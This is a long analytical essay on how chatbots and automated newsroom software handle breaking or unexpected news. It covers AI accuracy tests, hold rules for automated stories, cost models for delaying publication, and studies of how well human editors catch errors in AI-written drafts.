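CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* describes an earlier Tow Center test that asked eight tools to identify news articles and found the same reluctance to decline in most of them. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong, signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Identifying an article differs from explaining a new event, but Copilot's results show that a company could sell a chatbot that often declined.

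In July 2024, after a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, Meta set its chatbot, Meta AI, to give a stock reply that it could not provide information about the shooting. Critics accused the company of censorship. When Meta later let the chatbot answer, some of its replies denied that the shooting had happened, and the company apologised and blamed hallucination. The stock reply was unhelpful, but it accurately described what the chatbot could offer. It also depended on someone at Meta noticing the event and adding a rule, which is practical for an assassination attempt but not for the thousands of smaller events that happen each day.

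### Tests that reward denial

NewsGuard audits chatbots for a different error, repeating false claims. In January 2026, it tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on ten false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Every claim in that audit was false, so a chatbot that rejected all surprising news would look perfect on this measure. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, which warned about misinformation on social media, would have been a good one if the capture had been a hoax. The audit is still useful because repeating propaganda does harm, but training a model only to do well on it could make the Maduro error more common.

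The later test by NPR and NewsGuard, published in August 2026, has the same limitation. It used 30 questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that six chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than four search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. According to Abu-Fadel, all the chatbots caught the false premise about the Kyiv monastery. The testers would have needed some questions about real attacks that sounded equally unlikely to find out whether the chatbots had looked up the attack or just considered the claim implausible.

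### Same-day news in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, came closer to testing chatbots on true news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, about a month after the capture, they turned each day's stories from six regional BBC News services into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Each question had five possible answers and asked for a detail, such as the city that would host the next round of peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. They put every question to six chatbots with web search switched on.

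| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are much higher than the Maduro test would suggest, but they are somewhat inflated because the answer options contain hints. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the exercise on one day in April with and without options, and accuracy fell from about 87 per cent to about 70 per cent when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

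Without web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 per cent. The drop confirms that their success depended on searching, but these scores are still far above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Some questions concerned old facts in new stories, such as the date a Turkish district split from its neighbour. A well-informed person could probably guess the answers to others. Most news isn't very surprising, so a model that chooses the most likely answer will often be right.

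Suzgun and colleagues also used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 per cent, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33 per cent it had found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English page that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent and answered 10. This error was especially common for Hindi questions, which the chatbots answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services.

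Only 123 of the 12,600 answers, about 1 per cent, were "inference override" errors, in which a model answered from its own reasoning or prior beliefs instead of what it had found. This suggests that chatbots rarely reject a report outright once they have found the right page. However, the questions came from whatever the BBC published in those two weeks, and probably few of those stories were as surprising as the capture of a president.

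A summary of Wired's article may be an example of such an override. Wired reported the United States' capture of Maduro as a fact, but the AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* says Wired tested chatbots with "a fabricated scenario" in which the capture happened. If a language model wrote the summary, as seems likely, it replaced a fact in its input with a claim that was more plausible given its training. A web search would not have prevented this error, and other chatbots can now find the summary online.

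### Spotting a falsehood and finding the answer

For four days, the same researchers also changed one detail in each of their North American questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. A good answer would either point out the error or recover the true facts despite it. Scores for the four leading chatbots in this test, which had been 88 to 96 per cent on the unaltered questions, fell to between 19 and 70 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives both measures for three of them:

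| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Gave the correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy, at 19 per cent. Grok 4 flagged the fewest errors of the three in the table but gave the most correct answers, because its search often found the right facts even when it had not detected the error in the question. This is encouraging for questions like Wired's, because better search, unlike challenging more premises, also helps when the premise is true.

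Other tests in 2026 suggest that denial may no longer be the main problem. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, an informal comparison, asked how Iran's air defences had affected the US and Israeli strikes of 28 February. All three chatbots discussed the strikes as real, but ChatGPT included unconfirmed details about destroyed systems, while Claude separated confirmed information from speculation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error.

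The share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports the 2026 figure.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether a chatbot's answer depends on the day. Every day for ten weeks, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented old information as current, or missed changes to policies and official figures. A handful were clearly inconsistent, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.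 A change in a benefit rule or an official figure may not make headlines as the capture of a president does, so a user who gets an outdated answer has little reason to ask again.

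## Rules that stop a story from being published automatically

Chatbots almost never decline to answer a question about the news. Newsroom software can withhold a story, but only if someone has written a hold rule that specifies a condition the program can check and what to do with the story when that condition is met.

Under one of the bluntest rules, the Norwegian news agency NTB decided that its football software would write nothing about a match with any exceptional feature. Its staff settled on this after worrying a good deal about how to handle outliers, according to *Automated Content Production*. They had plenty of time to look for odd cases, since sports editors tested and adjusted at least 70 or 80 versions before the launch.

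Diakopoulos doesn't list the features that counted as exceptional, but a 31–0 score would presumably have been one. Under the rule, readers get no automated story about the match they would most like to read about, so the rule works well only if a reporter writes one. Klackspark also alerted reporters to unusual matches, but it published its routine summaries automatically. Which policy is better depends on whether the template's sentences stay true when the match is unusual. "Northfield won comfortably" is a silly but true description of a 31–0 win, while a routine report on an abandoned match could well be false.

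NTB also held back individual sentences. *Automated news in practice* (Danzon-Chambaud, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on 30 interviews with people at 23 news organisations, quotes one of the agency's editors on why its football stories don't mention the weather. A program with access to the forecast might write that it was a beautiful Sunday afternoon even though an unexpected hailstorm had delayed the match by 15 minutes. Leaving out the weather prevents that error without needing a trigger to stop the story. Readers still don't learn about the hailstorm, but omitting it seems better than risking a false statement.

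The Belgian newspaper group Sudpresse similarly kept its wording neutral for 5–0 defeats. Its supplier, LabSense, had suggested writing that the losing team was "crushed". But in Belgian football, officials can also record a 5–0 result when one side forfeits the match, and the data didn't show what had happened on the pitch.

### When a delay is worth its cost

The decision to hold a story is like a chatbot's decision to search. Holding makes sense when

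chance of error × cost of error > cost of delay

This assumes that the checker will find the error. If checkers find only some errors, the left side has to be multiplied by the share they find.

Suppose an agency publishes 3,000 earnings stories a quarter, about as many as the AP did in 2015. Suppose also, using invented figures, that holding a story costs $20 in editor's time and lateness, and publishing a seriously wrong one costs $2,000 in corrections and lost trust. The agency should hold any story with more than a 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, because $20 is 1 per cent of $2,000.

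If six of the 3,000 stories are wrong, the average story has a 0.2 per cent chance of error and an expected cost of $4, so the agency should publish it at once. But suppose five of the six errors are among 60 stories reporting that a share price has fallen by more than half since January. Each of those 60 has about an 8 per cent chance of error and an expected cost of $167, so an editor should check it before publication.

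| Policy | Stories held | Cost of delays | Cost of published errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold nothing | 0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Hold reported falls of more than half | 60 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $3,200 |
| Hold everything | 3,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

Whether the risk of an error justifies delaying a story depends on the customer. Reuters and Bloomberg sell terminals to traders and fill them with automated headlines such as "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14." That headline is useless to a trader who gets it a minute late. Even an 8 per cent chance of error doesn't justify a delay if the delay costs $500 instead of $20. Diakopoulos writes that finance appears to be the only field where full automation has caught on, because these customers value speed enough to tolerate some errors. The AP's earnings stories, by contrast, went out five minutes to an hour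 after a company's announcement, mostly for newspaper readers who would hardly have noticed another ten minutes.

An hour's delay would ruin an earthquake alert, but some automated stories can wait for days. In 2019 the BBC automated local stories on waiting times in hospital emergency departments and updated them monthly. Danzon-Chambaud reports that the team waited a while after each new set of figures came out before running extra checks, since public bodies sometimes withdraw or amend what they have just released. One check compared the new figures with the ones already published, so that the BBC wouldn't run the same story twice.

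The weak point in the formula is the chance of error. An agency can estimate it by counting past faults, but it has no count for a fault that has never happened, so it can't use the formula to identify which stories to worry about.

### The AP's check for extreme values

The AP has checks for "wild anomalies" in its financial data, such as a share price falling by 90 per cent, and a way to alert an editor. Diakopoulos mentions these checks when discussing how hackers might alter a data feed to make a company seem to have beaten its forecasts, then profit from the trades that followed. He adds that subtler manipulation could still get through.

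Subtler mistakes could also get past the check. The automated Netflix story of July 2015, as quoted by Business Insider, reported a fall of 71 per cent, which a threshold of 90 per cent would have let through. But the check may not have failed in this case. Diakopoulos gives no date for it, so the agency may have added it after the error. He also offers 90 per cent only as an example and doesn't say over what period the program measures the fall.

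The threshold is a poor fit for stock splits in general. If the software compares a new share with an old one,

reported change = r ÷ n − 1

where n is the number of new shares for each old one and r is the true value of a holding now, divided by its value at the start. For Netflix, r was 2.03 and n was 7, which gives −0.71. With the same split, the reported fall reaches 90 per cent only if r is 0.7 or less, meaning that shareholders have really lost at least 30 per cent. The check would therefore have caught the mistake at a struggling company and missed it at a thriving one. Companies usually split their shares after the price has risen, so the thriving company is the more likely case.

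A one-day comparison works better, but a 90 per cent threshold is too high. It would have missed Netflix's overnight drop of 86 per cent, and a split has to be about 10-for-1 to reach it. Lowering the threshold to 45 per cent would catch nearly every split of 2-for-1 or more, with few false holds, since large companies rarely lose half their value in a day. The rule should also cover rises. When a company merges ten old shares into one, the price seems to rise tenfold, and a program that checks only for falls will report a large gain, even though companies that merge their shares are often in trouble.

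The AP has an easier remedy for splits. Lisa Gibbs, the business editor who helped introduce the automated stories, told Diakopoulos that an editor on the breaking-news desk keeps track of companies that split their shares or move their headquarters. She estimated that this took the staff about two hours a month. Few methods would work better for known types of change, but this one doesn't help with types that aren't on the editor's list. A check on extreme values might still help with those.

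### Duplicate systems at Reuters

Diakopoulos writes that Reuters runs its financial automation with "double and triple redundancy" and, in some cases, a human fallback. Redundancy usually means that a second system takes over when the first breaks down, so customers still get the story. This kind of backup won't stop a false figure that doesn't crash the first system.

Duplicate systems can also check each other, with the program holding a story when their results differ. Suppose each of two systems misreads one company announcement in 100. If they err independently, both will misread the same announcement only once in 10,000. But if the company has published a wrong number, both systems will read it correctly and agree on it. Similarly, ShakeAlert's requirement for four sensors failed because one communications fault affected three of them. Diakopoulos's short description fits either arrangement.

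Unlike an automatic rule, a human reviewer may notice that an announcement makes no sense. But the reviewer sees only the cases that the system passes on, so the system also needs a rule for when to involve a person.

Some of the triggers at Reuters are known. An editor there told Danzon-Chambaud that the software won't send out stories with missing data or illogical calculations, such as division by zero. That happens easily in earnings stories because

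percentage change = (new profit − old profit) ÷ old profit

If Harrow Bend Brewing broke even last year, the program has to divide by zero, and the rule stops the story. But suppose the brewery lost 10 cents a share last year and earned 5 cents this year. The formula gives 15 ÷ −10, or −150 per cent. This calculation is valid, so the rule doesn't stop the story, and the program publishes a report that profits have collapsed at a company that has just returned to profit. Experienced developers know about this problem and write another rule for it.

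### Election nights

The Washington Post's election alerts mainly pointed reporters to possible stories, although they are sometimes taken for a safeguard against errors. Before the US election of November 2016, the paper announced that its program, Heliograf, would cover nearly 500 races. The software would also message reporters on Slack, a workplace chat service, "when incumbents are lagging and races are called", according to Mullin (2016). An incumbent falling behind is unusual enough to interest a reporter, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the alert stopped the automated story from being published.

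The Post had hold rules by the time one of its executives spoke to Danzon-Chambaud. Its scripts produced an error message if the vote shares added up to more than 100 per cent, or if something other than a number appeared where a number should be. The first rule can miss a typing error. If the clerk typed 4,120 votes instead of 1,420 and the rival candidate had 1,900, a program would calculate shares of 68.4 and 31.6 per cent from those totals. The shares add up to 100, so the script would produce no error message and the story would name the wrong winner. The rule helps when the percentages and the totals come from separate places, or when a supplier has counted some votes twice in one of them.

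For the 2020 presidential election, the Post's reporters and editors also listed strange outcomes that the software might have to describe. The paper had a text ready for one of them, a 269–269 tie in the electoral college, which didn't happen. When somebody has thought of an outcome, preparing a text is better than holding the story, because readers get the news without waiting.

The BBC went much further at the British general election of December 2019 and held every story until an editor had approved it. BBC News' *General Election 2019* (2019) counts 649 such stories in English and 40 in Welsh. The templates covered a party holding, losing or gaining a seat, and the results feed filled them in. Robert McKenzie, who edited the BBC's experimental unit News Labs, said the method was to "think of every conceivable permutation of a story in advance". He also said the stories contained no analysis,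 so journalists added some by hand for a few important seats, such as Kensington.

The software also marked some seats for special attention. Before the election, the BBC's political researchers helped to list seats that were "highly volatile", meaning likely to change hands after decades with one party, or "high profile", such as the prime minister's. When the result for a listed seat came in, the Slack message to the editors included a note on the seat, sometimes with background that journalists had written beforehand, as BBC News Labs' *General election 2019* (2019) describes. A list like this can't include an upset that nobody expected, but that mattered less at the BBC than it would have elsewhere because an editor also opened the stories about unlisted seats.

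Holding every story for checking meant that about a dozen journalists had to handle 689 stories in ten hours, or one story per person every ten minutes. Checking a story took far less time. One editor told Danzon-Chambaud that he had spent ten minutes adding local knowledge to the story about his own constituency, when he could have checked ten others. Others polished their stories more than they needed to, and publication fell behind schedule. The only mistake anyone spotted that night came from a journalist outside the project, who changed a correct "Sir" and first name into "Sir" and surname.

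Holding every story for a check that took about a minute was the right decision, because a wrong election result from the BBC would have been very damaging. BBC News Labs wrote that the stories were "accurate and dependable in advance of editing", but nobody could have known that beforehand.

Before the election, running the templates on old results revealed at least one serious fault. The software decided whether a seat had changed hands by checking whether the winner was the same person as last time. Steve Barclay, the Brexit secretary, appeared as Stephen in the 2017 data and as Steve in 2019, so the software treated him as a new MP and wrote a headline about a Conservative gain, even though his party already held the seat. A more general rule would hold back any story in which a party gains a seat it already had, whatever the cause of the error.

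### Nine newsrooms in the pandemic

Newsrooms know about elections months ahead, but in early 2020 they had to automate stories about COVID-19 using data that health authorities were still working out how to publish. CJR's *Covering COVID-19 with automated news* (2021), a study by Danzon-Chambaud, looks at nine news organisations in eight countries. Seven of the organisations already had experience of automation. The study draws on nine interviews from July to December 2020, mostly with people who had built or managed the systems. The interviewees described their problems frankly, but the study doesn't count errors, so it can't show how well the remedies worked.

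| Newsroom | Problem with the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayerischer Rundfunk, Germany | New figures that appeared to be wrong | Show the previous day's figures with a warning |
| Helsingin Sanomat, Finland | An online table whose columns kept moving | Alert the staff, who enter the numbers by hand |
| The Times, Britain | New figures at any time from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Alert the staff only when the data carry today's date |
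| Canadian Press | Regional governments publishing at different times and in different forms | Have reporters type the numbers into a shared spreadsheet |
| RADAR, Britain | Figures that the authorities changed later | Keep a record of every number used |

When new data looked wrong, the daily newsletter of Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, used the previous day's figures and told readers that they were out of date. Unlike Quakebot's note, this warning appeared only when there was a sign of a problem. The method works for numbers that change slowly. Even in an epidemic that doubles every three days, yesterday's total is only about a fifth lower than today's. For an earthquake or a share price, yesterday's figure would be useless. The rule also can't catch wrong figures that look right, so the broadcaster corrected the newsletter afterwards in those cases.

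At Helsingin Sanomat, a Finnish newspaper, the rule depended on where a figure came from rather than on its value. The national health institute released its morning figures through a stable feed, which the software could use directly. The afternoon figures came in a web table whose columns could change, so the number of hospital patients might move from one column to another. A program that always read the third column would then have reported some other number as hospital patients, and a range check might well have missed the error. The software therefore only told the staff that the table had changed, and someone entered the numbers in a spreadsheet that the software could use to write the story. The institute tended to rearrange the table just before the weekend, so the data team had to work on several Friday evenings.

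Canadian Press reporters typed figures into a shared spreadsheet because the agency couldn't wait for official websites, which might publish a number six or seven hours after a minister announced it. Several times, someone pasted in something that wasn't a number, or added a comma or a decimal point, and all the calculations stopped. This was annoying but fairly safe, since a broken spreadsheet publishes nothing and people notice it. A wrong but valid number would not have stopped the calculations, so it would have been harder to notice.

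At first, a person at The Times checked every text. Journalists generated the story on a separate web page and pasted it into the paper's publishing system after editorial checks, by which time the numbers might be out of date. The data team eventually got permission to republish a story without an editorial check if only the numbers had changed. The story still needed a check if the lead changed, as when the centre of the pandemic moved from China to Europe.

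Sending a story to an editor whenever its main point changes is a clever rule, because nobody has to predict what the new lead will be. But the rule misses errors that don't change the main point. If a health agency added a zero to the day's case count, the lead could stay the same apart from the number, and the system would publish the tenfold error without a check.

The paper's other rule, the check for today's date, stopped staff from treating yesterday's data as new. The data came from a feed whose structure, CJR said, "seemed to change every half an hour". But data with today's date can still include older events. Journalists at the Swedish news service Omni were shocked to see deaths surge at the start of each week, until they realised that hospital statistics offices had been closed over the weekend.

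Suppose ten people die in a region every day, but hospitals report only two deaths on Saturday and two on Sunday. The other 16 are added on Monday, for a total of 26. A template that compares each day with the one before would report that deaths had risen thirteenfold. Since 26 is the correct count of deaths reported on Monday, the authority has nothing to correct. The weekly total is still 70, or ten a day, and a story based on weekly figures would be right. Helsingin Sanomat compared weeks in this way, but the health institute at first published only the current day's situation, so the newspaper had to store the figures itself for two weeks before its first comparison.

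Some problems were too numerous to cover with rules. NTB had to deal with 356 Norwegian municipalities that each published their data differently. If each changed its web page just once a year, something would break almost every day. An editor there also said the data were sometimes wrong and stayed wrong, so waiting for a correction did not solve the problem.

### Can a rule catch what nobody thought of?

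Nearly all these rules cover a case that someone had already identified. Somebody at Reuters thought of division by zero, somebody at the Post thought of a tie, and the AP's editors learned about stock splits. So it seems that no hold rule could catch an unanticipated event.

The rule about changed leads at The Times suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A newsroom can write rules about signs of trouble instead of particular events. It can hold any story with an empty field, a value outside the range of past values, or a date that is too old or in the future. The date rule would have stopped Quakebot's report of the 1925 earthquake. But such rules work much better on some surprises than on others. The cases below come from Danzon-Chambaud and CJR, except for the two ways of recording a cancelled match, which are hypothetical.

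| Surprise | Would one of the three broad rules catch it? |
|---|---|
| A cancelled match with no score | Yes, because a field is empty |
| A cancelled match that the supplier enters as 0–0 | No |
| Hospital patients move to another column | Only if the number now in their place is unusual |
| Weekend deaths arrive on Monday | Probably, as an unusually high value |
| An MP appears under a different first name | No |
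| Most Swiss voters accept a proposal but most cantons reject it | No |
| A hailstorm delays a match | Only if the feed includes times |

Cancelled matches were a problem in the pandemic. A technologist at Bayerischer Rundfunk recalled that other organisations' programs had reported on them "in a very weird way". An error in a story about a Swiss referendum could have got past all three rules. Some Swiss referendums need a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters, and a journalist at the media group Tamedia said he could easily have forgotten this when he wrote the templates. The story would then have announced that a proposal had passed with 52 per cent of the vote when it had failed. Every figure would have been present, current and normal, so only someone who knew the voting rules could have seen the error.

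Broad rules also stop many stories that are perfectly correct. For the rule about past ranges, the number is easy to work out. Suppose a company has reported n quarterly profits and nothing about its business has changed. The next figure is as likely as any of the others to be the highest of them all, so it has a chance of 1 in n + 1 of setting a record. The same goes for the lowest, and therefore

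chance of a false hold = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

| Earlier values | Chance that an ordinary new value falls outside their range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 14 | 13% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 1,999 | 0.1% |

Five years of quarterly results give 20 past values of a field for each company. If the rule holds every story in which the new value falls outside that range, an agency with 3,000 companies would hold about 286 stories a quarter, even if every number were right. At $20 each, the delays cost about $5,700, so the rule pays for itself if it stops three errors that would cost $2,000 each. But if the agency applies the rule to five unrelated fields, about 39 per cent of the stories will have at least one value outside its range. The delays then cost nearly $24,000, and the rule would have to stop 12 errors to pay for itself, but the example contains only six.

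A wider range would let most stories about ordinary records through and still catch an unadjusted stock split. The program could hold a story only when a value is more than double the old record, or it could compare each company with thousands of others instead of with its own short history.

No such adjustment helps when there is little past data to compare with, as is often the case in a new event. In the first days of the pandemic, the total number of cases set a record every day. A rule about past ranges would have held every story, and an editor who gets the same alert every evening will probably start approving stories without reading them. The rule about empty fields has a similar weakness in local sport, because small clubs supply much less data than big ones. If the software requires every field, it will produce stories about the national league but not about the neighbourhood teams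 it was bought to cover. To avoid that, somebody has to decide which fields are optional.

Broad rules are still worth having because they are easy to write and the worst data errors, like Quakebot's and the AP's, tend to leave obvious signs. The rules can usually catch errors of this kind even if nobody foresaw them. They usually miss unforeseen problems when the numbers keep their usual form but mean something else, and always miss them when the feed contains no trace of the event.

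A false hold can also be harder to discover than a false story. Quakebot once failed to report a noticeable earthquake far out in the Pacific because it lay outside the area the program covered, Diakopoulos writes, and the Los Angeles Times then extended the area. The earthquake hadn't been excluded by the paper's other limit, a minimum magnitude of 3.0 set by its editors. People who feel an earthquake are likely to notice if no story appears. But if a rule holds a story about a small company's results or a sixth-division match, probably nobody will complain, and the newsroom won't learn that the rule is too strict unless the program keeps a list of what it held.

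## How well human editors catch automated errors

Hold rules stop only stories that meet a written condition, so most newsrooms also rely on a person to read the text before publication. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites work by de-Lima-Santos and colleagues on newsrooms in 17 countries, where almost all AI guidelines required human supervision. In a Reuters Institute survey, 44 per cent of UK journalists said their main outlet had rules on human oversight of AI. An editor can in principle notice any error, including those no programmer thought of, but editors have also let through some very simple ones.

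### Three per cent of $10,000

In November 2022 the US technology site CNET began using AI to draft short explainers on personal finance. CNET said its editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. It claimed that staff had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" every article, and each one carried an editor's name. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that in January 2023, after Futurism pointed out errors in one explainer, CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them (53 per cent).

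The explainer was about compound interest. It stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3 per cent, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 in interest after a year. The correct figures are

interest = $10,000 × 0.03 = $300

balance = $10,000 + $300 = $10,300

The draft gave the balance as the interest, a figure 34 times too high. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* (2023) lists four more errors in the same article, including a similar one in a second example based on the first. In another of the errors, according to The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*, CNET gave the interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4 per cent as $1,000, which is 4 per cent of the original sum. A borrower who repays the loan monthly over five years pays about $2,600 in interest, which is less than $1,000 a year because the balance keeps falling.

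CNET's editors could have caught the savings error without an outside source, because 3 per cent interest cannot more than double someone's money in a year. The subject was also familiar. Their job was therefore easier than checking a story about an unexpected event.

CNET hasn't published how many errors its editors fixed before publication, so the 53 per cent doesn't measure the share they missed. The figure also includes minor faults such as incomplete company names, and CNET described only a "small number" of the corrections as substantial. Still, its own staff found many of these faults once they looked for them, which suggests that the editors had missed them more through inattention than through lack of knowledge.

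CNET's editors may not have put enough effort into reviewing its AI-written articles. The Desk questioned whether they were really reviewing them, and CNET admitted that in some cases an editor hadn't properly used the tool for detecting copied text. In The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023), Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wondered whether the "seemingly authoritative AI voice" had led editors to lower their guard. Gizmodo pointed out that an editor can usually assume a human writer tried to get the facts right but has to question every phrase of an AI draft, and CNET published up to 12 of these articles in a day.

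A more recent, smaller experiment had a similar outcome. The Daily Beast, a US political tabloid, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the guardrails. One error is not enough to judge the guardrails, which may have stopped many others.

### Who can check cheaply

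Norwegian newsrooms have had better results, at least by their own account. Christoph Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, asked three news organisations what resources human checking requires. Trattner (2026) describes the process at VG, the country's largest newspaper, in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. In October the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

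The most useful figures come from the regional daily Bergens Tidende, where reporters write 15 to 20 stories of their own a day and AI writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimated the times involved.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
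| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

Trattner argues that the check takes little time because the reporter already knows what a correct summary would contain. Someone who didn't do the work has to find that out first. He contrasts the newspaper's reporters with 1,150 US office workers in a survey, who said they spent nearly two hours on each piece of "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. He concedes that the comparison is loose because the survey covered longer documents.

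Vold guessed that one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or because the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. The reporter is the ideal person to catch that omission. Vold wrote that invented facts turn up "almost never". But Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, the owner of both newspapers, told Trattner that they are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Both may be right, since summarising one finished article is a narrow task.

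Trattner acknowledges that he is not a neutral observer, because Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs and he is preparing a grant application with the third newspaper, Fjell-Ljom. He also acknowledges that nobody had measured anything. Vold's figure of one in ten can include only the faults that somebody noticed, and his statement that the paper has never, as far as it knows, published a critical mistake this way has the same limitation.

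Reporters who know a story seem to spot errors in it more easily, but they still have to read every sentence closely. At the Sacramento Bee, the reporters who had written the original story reviewed the AI version and missed a sentence that mixed up different women's experiences.

Many newsrooms can't have the original reporter check the automated article, or choose not to. In Cleveland, the editor Chris Quinn hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn other reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). This gives reporters more time to gather information, but the checker starts out knowing less than they do. The checker is even further from the reporting at the Norwegian tabloid Dagbladet, where a reporter puts an article from, for example, the Daily Mail into what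 the paper's AI manager called a "quotation story machine" and gets a draft within seconds. The reporter can compare the draft with the source article but has no first-hand knowledge of whether that article is right.

Some errors are easy for anyone to catch. The newsletter News Machines reports that VG showed other newsroom leaders the mistakes of its experimental product VGX, which had called the Swedish king Norway's head of state, an error any Norwegian reader would have noticed.

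### How long an editor should look

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, using a formula that the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out in the 1940s. If an editor reads steadily, with no idea where an error might be, each further minute has the same chance of turning it up. Then

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where V is the number of minutes spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, the chances are as follows.

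| Minutes spent checking | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 86% |

Any editor who reviewed Quakebot's false story had about a minute to check it. For a text of a few sentences, κ is probably much less than five minutes, but the table shows why a quick look at a longer text is a weak safeguard.

How long is long enough? Suppose a missed error costs 600 minutes of someone's time later on, while fixing one before publication takes ten. In Lijo's model, an editor should keep looking until the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error has fallen to

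κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of a fix) = 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85%

If one draft in ten has an error, checking a draft takes about 12 minutes. But an editor who believes that only one in 100 does will stop after about 50 seconds, and 8.5 per cent of the published stories will contain errors instead of 0.85 per cent. The editor will also look more productive, because time records don't show the missed errors.

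In the model, a sensible editor spends less time checking as the software improves, so the share of published stories with errors stays at 0.85 per cent. That share falls only once the software's own error rate drops below 0.85 per cent and checking is no longer worth the time. Real editors don't do this calculation, and Lijo notes that the result is only approximate if they stop at the first error they find. Still, it is a reason to doubt that better software will automatically mean fewer published mistakes.

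### Why people accept a bad draft

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. Researchers have found it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

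*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) suggests that journalists' training to be critical protects them less than one might expect against AI errors. The newsroom study followed five people who made short news videos with ReelFramer, an AI tool that suggests characters and writes a script from a news article. An editor reviewed the first version of each of their 26 videos and recorded whether the AI or the person had introduced each fault.

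| Faults | Introduced by the AI | Introduced by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Major, requiring a complete reshoot | 11 | 4 |
| Minor, requiring a partial reshoot | 15 | 4 |

The video makers had to speak the lines on camera, so they could hardly have skimmed the scripts. They still kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute news. When asked why, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

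The study shows that people passed faults that an editor who hadn't worked on the script could see. They got better at catching faults over time. Everyone's first video needed a complete reshoot, but some of the later ones needed no changes. The study doesn't show that the AI made the videos worse, because there was no matching set made without it, and a tool that drafts most of the scripts will naturally introduce most of the faults. Many of the faults were in tone or length, and only four of the AI's 26 concerned missing or unclear facts.

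One episode fits Trattner's argument well. A video maker had written the original article, which involved domestic abuse. She found the AI's light-hearted scripts unsuitable and wrote her own. The video got by far the most views of any in the study. She went back to the tool for her later videos.

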